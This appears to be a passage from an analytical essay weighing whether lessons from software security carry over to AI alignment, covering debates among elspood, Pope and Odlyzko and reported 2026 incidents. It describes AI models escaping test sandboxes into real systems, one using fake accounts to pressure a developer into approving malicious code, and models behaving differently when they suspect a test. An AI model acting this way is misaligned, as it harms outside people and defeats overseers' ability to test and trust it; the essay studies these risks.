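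Elspood still recommends collecting examples of failures, because the software industry needed many of them before most developers understood the right fix. When a commenter objected that a few people had known the fix from the start, elspood replied that it still took a long time to spread and to define precisely. Elspood expects less opportunity to learn with AI, because the first real example may be fatal.

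After years of this work, elspood looked for ways to make whole kinds of flaw impossible to write, and found practical ones for roughly 80 percent of vulnerabilities in web applications. That figure is one person's estimate, but far more hopeful than the rest of the post. The methods may not help AI developers much, because they often worked by taking dangerous capabilities away from programmers, and elspood doubts that most AI research could continue under similar limits.

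Elspood's post also claimed that real assurance requires formal proof, and that such proof is impossible because no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem). A commenter pointed out that this theorem still allows a checker that returns "secure," "insecure" or "don't know." Programmers can then rewrite their code until the checker returns "secure." The seL4 team did roughly this by designing a kernel that it could prove correct.

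Elspood agreed and settled on the weaker claim that people can probably design systems that a machine can check for the properties they want, "if such qualities can also be formally defined." That makes the specification the main obstacle, as it was for the HACMS aircraft. In the same exchange, elspood conceded that alignment is in many ways a separate problem from software security and that people might even solve it first.

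### Pope's reply that training is not an attacker

In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, a response to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky, AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that neural networks are too strange for intuitions from computer security to apply (Pope, 2023). Researchers can swap neighboring layers of a model without hurting its performance much, whereas swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol usually ruins it. They can also train copies of a model on different tasks and add up the weight changes to get one model that does all the tasks well. Larger models also tend to be more robust.

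These examples show that networks tolerate changes that weren't designed to break them, as an attacker's would be. The Multics hardware likewise survived a year of automated probing but not a deliberate attack. Commenters similarly noted that attackers can fool image classifiers with carefully chosen inputs, and that programs that play Go better than any human lose to simple strategies aimed at their weaknesses.

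Pope's argument about adaptation is better. A defense that blocks 99 percent of new attacks soon blocks almost none, because attackers study it and adapt. But if a training method gives an AI good values 99 percent of the time, it should keep working that often, because nothing in the training process will learn to defeat it. Pope agrees that users attack deployed models, but points out that ChatGPT does not steer ordinary conversations toward breaking its own rules. He adds that torture or starvation could make anyone behave badly, but nobody concludes from this that all people have bad values. He thinks it is enough for an AI to avoid situations that would corrupt it.

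The 99 percent is hypothetical, and a developer would need some way to measure it. Even at that rate, fifty independent training runs would have about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one AI with bad values (1 − 0.99^50). That failure might not matter if the developer notices it and trains another AI, so Pope's optimism depends on whether developers can recognize a failure before it becomes dangerous.

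Yudkowsky replied under the post but didn't address the 99 percent argument. He objected that Pope had chosen to answer an unrehearsed podcast meant for beginners, and he corrected Pope on a separate point about whether AI improves itself.

Another commenter took up the security comparison, arguing that in AI the intelligence to worry about is inside the system, so an alignment method might work only as long as the model isn't reasoning about it. Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would be an opponent and would call for a security mindset. But he said the mathematics of training is not an opponent, so researchers should focus on avoiding the creation of a misaligned AI.

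The commenter accepted this but answered that most combinations of training data and objective would produce a misaligned AI, so developers need a security mindset to choose well. Pope thinks good results are much easier to get, citing progress in training models to infer what people mean from limited instructions. They still disagree about how often training goes wrong, and fifty years of patching software provide very little evidence about that.

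### Warnings about failures that never matter

Some critics in the same debate think the security profession has bad incentives. Researchers who warn about an attack that never comes lose little, because people forget the warning, but they look foolish if they dismiss an attack that does come. They therefore have good reason to list everything that could go wrong. One critic proposed giving no credit for a warning until somebody has demonstrated the failure, even if only in a toy program.

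*Uncertainty in security* (2025), a lecture on the limits of what defenders can know, describes the related problem that security claims are unfalsifiable. A year without an attack doesn't refute a warning, because the attack could still come later.

The security record gives the critics some support. Attackers are known to have exploited only about 1.4 percent of the vulnerabilities published in 2026, and the many variants of Spectre have done little known harm. But a low rate of exploitation doesn't mean the reports were useless, because nobody could tell in advance which flaws attackers would choose, and developers fixed some before attackers could use them. Demanding a demonstration is reasonable if a toy version can show the problem, but much riskier if only a disaster would be convincing.

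Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, saying it offers theoretical arguments, parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. They are not neutral, since they were answering critics who say their AI work will destroy the world, but their complaint is also a fair criticism of the 2017 dialogues. By late 2026, though, people worried about misaligned AI could point to tests and real incidents.

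### Odlyzko's case for living with insecurity

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician and cryptographer, doubts that insecure software is such a serious problem. Schneier on Security's *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay* quotes the abstract of his essay "Cybersecurity is not very important." He writes that breaches are increasing, but the world is doing well and has had none of the predicted giant digital catastrophes. He argues that societies have coped with "chewing gum and baling wire," mostly by adapting methods that already worked in the physical world.

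Odlyzko explained his reasoning in a 2019 interview with Communications of the ACM. Organizations have known for decades how to prevent most of the damaging attacks, with measures such as backups and two-factor authentication, but often didn't bother because the losses were tolerable. In his view, accumulating patches generally makes systems more reliable, and the strange states that attackers exploit rarely come up in ordinary use. Messy code also helps defenders, because intruders seldom understand it well enough to leave no traces. Odlyzko expects a devastating cyberattack someday, but he sees it as something to recover from, like an earthquake or a solar storm. He would use formal verification for small systems that recovery depends on, such as those that run backups.

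His view has held up fairly well. WannaCry forced hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments, but they recovered. The number of published vulnerabilities doubled in 2026 without causing a catastrophe of the kind he was asked about.

However, much of this resilience depends on what attackers want. Odlyzko notes that criminals almost always aim to steal money or data without destroying systems. They need their victims' banks to keep working, and they risk arrest. In *Why Internet Security Is So Bad* (Schneier on Security, 2019), Bruce Schneier worries that automation, autonomy and physical agency will make computer security a matter of life and death.

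Odlyzko's argument applies to AI failures that people can recover from. A backup can restore a database that an AI agent deleted, but it can't help if a model has copied itself to computers its developer doesn't control.

### Three possible opponents

How far security history applies to an AI failure depends on who, if anyone, is looking for the flaw. It could be an outside attacker, the model itself or nobody:

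| | Outside attacker | The model itself | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A job applicant hides an instruction in a CV | An agent gets around its sandbox and conceals it | A model invents a citation |
| Are failures visible? | Often, once someone investigates | Perhaps not, if the model acts differently in tests | Usually, because nothing is hiding them |
| Are they survivable? | Mostly | It depends on what the model is able to do | Mostly, though many users may get the same error |
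| Does a fix generalize? | Partly, but attackers search for what it misses | Unknown | Often, and users meet the remaining cases only by chance |
| Can people write a specification? | For narrow rules | For some actions, but so far not for its aims | Yes for some errors, but average performance may be good enough |

Pope's view fits ordinary errors well. If nobody is searching for cases where a model invents citations, removing 99 percent of them removes about 99 percent of the harm. Training can also do better here than a software patch. A length check protects one line of C, but training a model not to invent citations in some cases can make it less likely to invent them in others.

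The security record applies almost directly when the adversary is an outside attacker. OpenAI's training made GPT-5.6 much harder to fool, but an attacker who can try thousands of times needs to succeed only once. Developers of hosted models can apply a fix for everyone at once, but they can't undo the harm if an attacker has already used the model to help build a weapon.

The model itself is the hardest case, because it can react to the test. Suppose a developer keeps training models until one passes a safety test. Half the training runs produce a model with good aims, which always passes. If a model with bad aims passes 20 percent of the time, one in six of the models that pass is bad. But if the bad models recognize the test and behave well during it, they all pass, and the test is worthless because half the models that pass are bad. Software flaws such as the 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD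 can be hard to find, but they don't change their behavior when someone is looking for them.

### Real incidents during safety tests

AI models broke into real computer systems several times in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that several OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment through a zero-day and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After OpenAI disclosed this on July 21, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to an organization's real systems.

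The search had missed a fourth incident, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found it in August while collecting records for the evaluation group METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. Anyone who read the right transcript could have seen these failures, but one went unnoticed in the company's records for about seven months.

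In all four cases, Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had made this untrue. These cases look more like accidents than opposition. Claude Mythos 5's behavior in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is harder to excuse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately enabled internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

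The model's assigned task was to retrieve the data, and it may have had no other goal. If so, the incident supports Coral's remark that a hard search for an outcome can be dangerous without any hostility. An agent could behave like an attacker because a rule prevents it from finishing its task. This makes it more plausible that a capable AI would be an adapting opponent, because it wouldn't need a secret plan.

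The incidents also count against elspood's prediction that alignment researchers probably wouldn't see several real examples of the same kind of failure. At least six had happened by August, including OpenAI's and AISI's, and people could learn from all of them. AISI, for example, no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. But elspood's worry may still apply to stronger models, whose first serious failure could be much worse than these.

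### The sandbox test of Mythos 5.2

In November, Anthropic reported results from tests that gave models tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, and the new Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

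The improvement depends partly on what counts as a failure. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic evaluation in which something outside a weakened sandbox would help the model finish a routine task. Recent Claude models still reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but they went on to behave in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models did. The 3.1 percent figure presumably covers a narrower kind of behavior.

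Anthropic may have lowered the figure by changing what the model tends to do, or the model may just have become better at recognizing tests. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explains the better behavior of models newer than Mythos 5.

Two published figures on test awareness show how much it matters whether the security record carries over to AI alignment. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's behavioral audits, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment test.

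Suppose, pessimistically, that the model never uses anything from outside the sandbox when it suspects a test. All the failures then come from the remaining scenarios:

| Share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test | Failure rate in the others |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 43% | 3.1 / 0.57 ≈ 5.4% |
| 96% | 3.1 / 0.04 ≈ 78% |

If test awareness is 43 percent, it can't explain most of the improvement, because 5.4 percent is still about a seventh of Mythos 5's rate, but if it is 96 percent, the model could be worse than Mythos 5 whenever it thinks its actions are real. Neither awareness figure comes from the sandbox test, and a model can consider that it is in a test without acting differently, so the 78 percent is a worst case rather than an estimate. cheema complains that Anthropic measures how often the model is aware of a test but says little about how this changes its behavior.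 It would help if Anthropic published separate failure rates for scenarios in which the model did and did not suspect a test.

O'Rahilly and Kaviani also found that simple measures could make models reach outside the sandbox up to 96 percent less often. One was to describe the sandbox and its rules to the model. If that alone makes a large difference, many of the failures were probably misunderstandings, since an opponent wouldn't stop just because someone had explained the rules. But the description might also make the model suspect that it is being tested.

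Engineers can write a precise specification for a sandbox, such as a list of the files an agent may open, and ordinary software can enforce it whether or not the model is aligned. The HACMS engineers used seL4 to enforce this kind of specification when they gave professional attackers control of one compartment. A sandbox built to that standard might have stopped the OpenAI models, which escaped through a software vulnerability. It would not stop an agent from misusing its permitted actions, for example by deliberately doing poor work on safety research.

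### METR's review and the role of limited capability

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its misaligned models was low as of July 2026. The METR reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

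The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic removed nothing and that they did not change their conclusions.

Limited capability keeps people safe for now, much as a vulnerability does no harm while nobody can exploit it. But that protection shrinks as models get stronger, and companies are trying to strengthen them as fast as they can. Yudkowsky warned in 2017 against relying on an AI's lack of ability, and METR's judgment suggests that developers were still doing so nine years later. Pope could answer that nobody has shown these models to have harmful aims that greater ability would make dangerous.

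Anthropic has become somewhat less confident too. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of the incidents in its cyber tests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses different kinds of misalignment separately. It considers it very unlikely that a model has severe, unknown misalignment that affects its behavior everywhere. If a model did, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, compared with "likely" for misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain situations. The report also treats irreversible threats separately from most reversible ones. It lists as limitations that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes and that their abilities might change suddenly as they get larger. If both happened in the same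 model, developers could lose the safety that comes from its limited abilities before their tests showed that they needed other safeguards.
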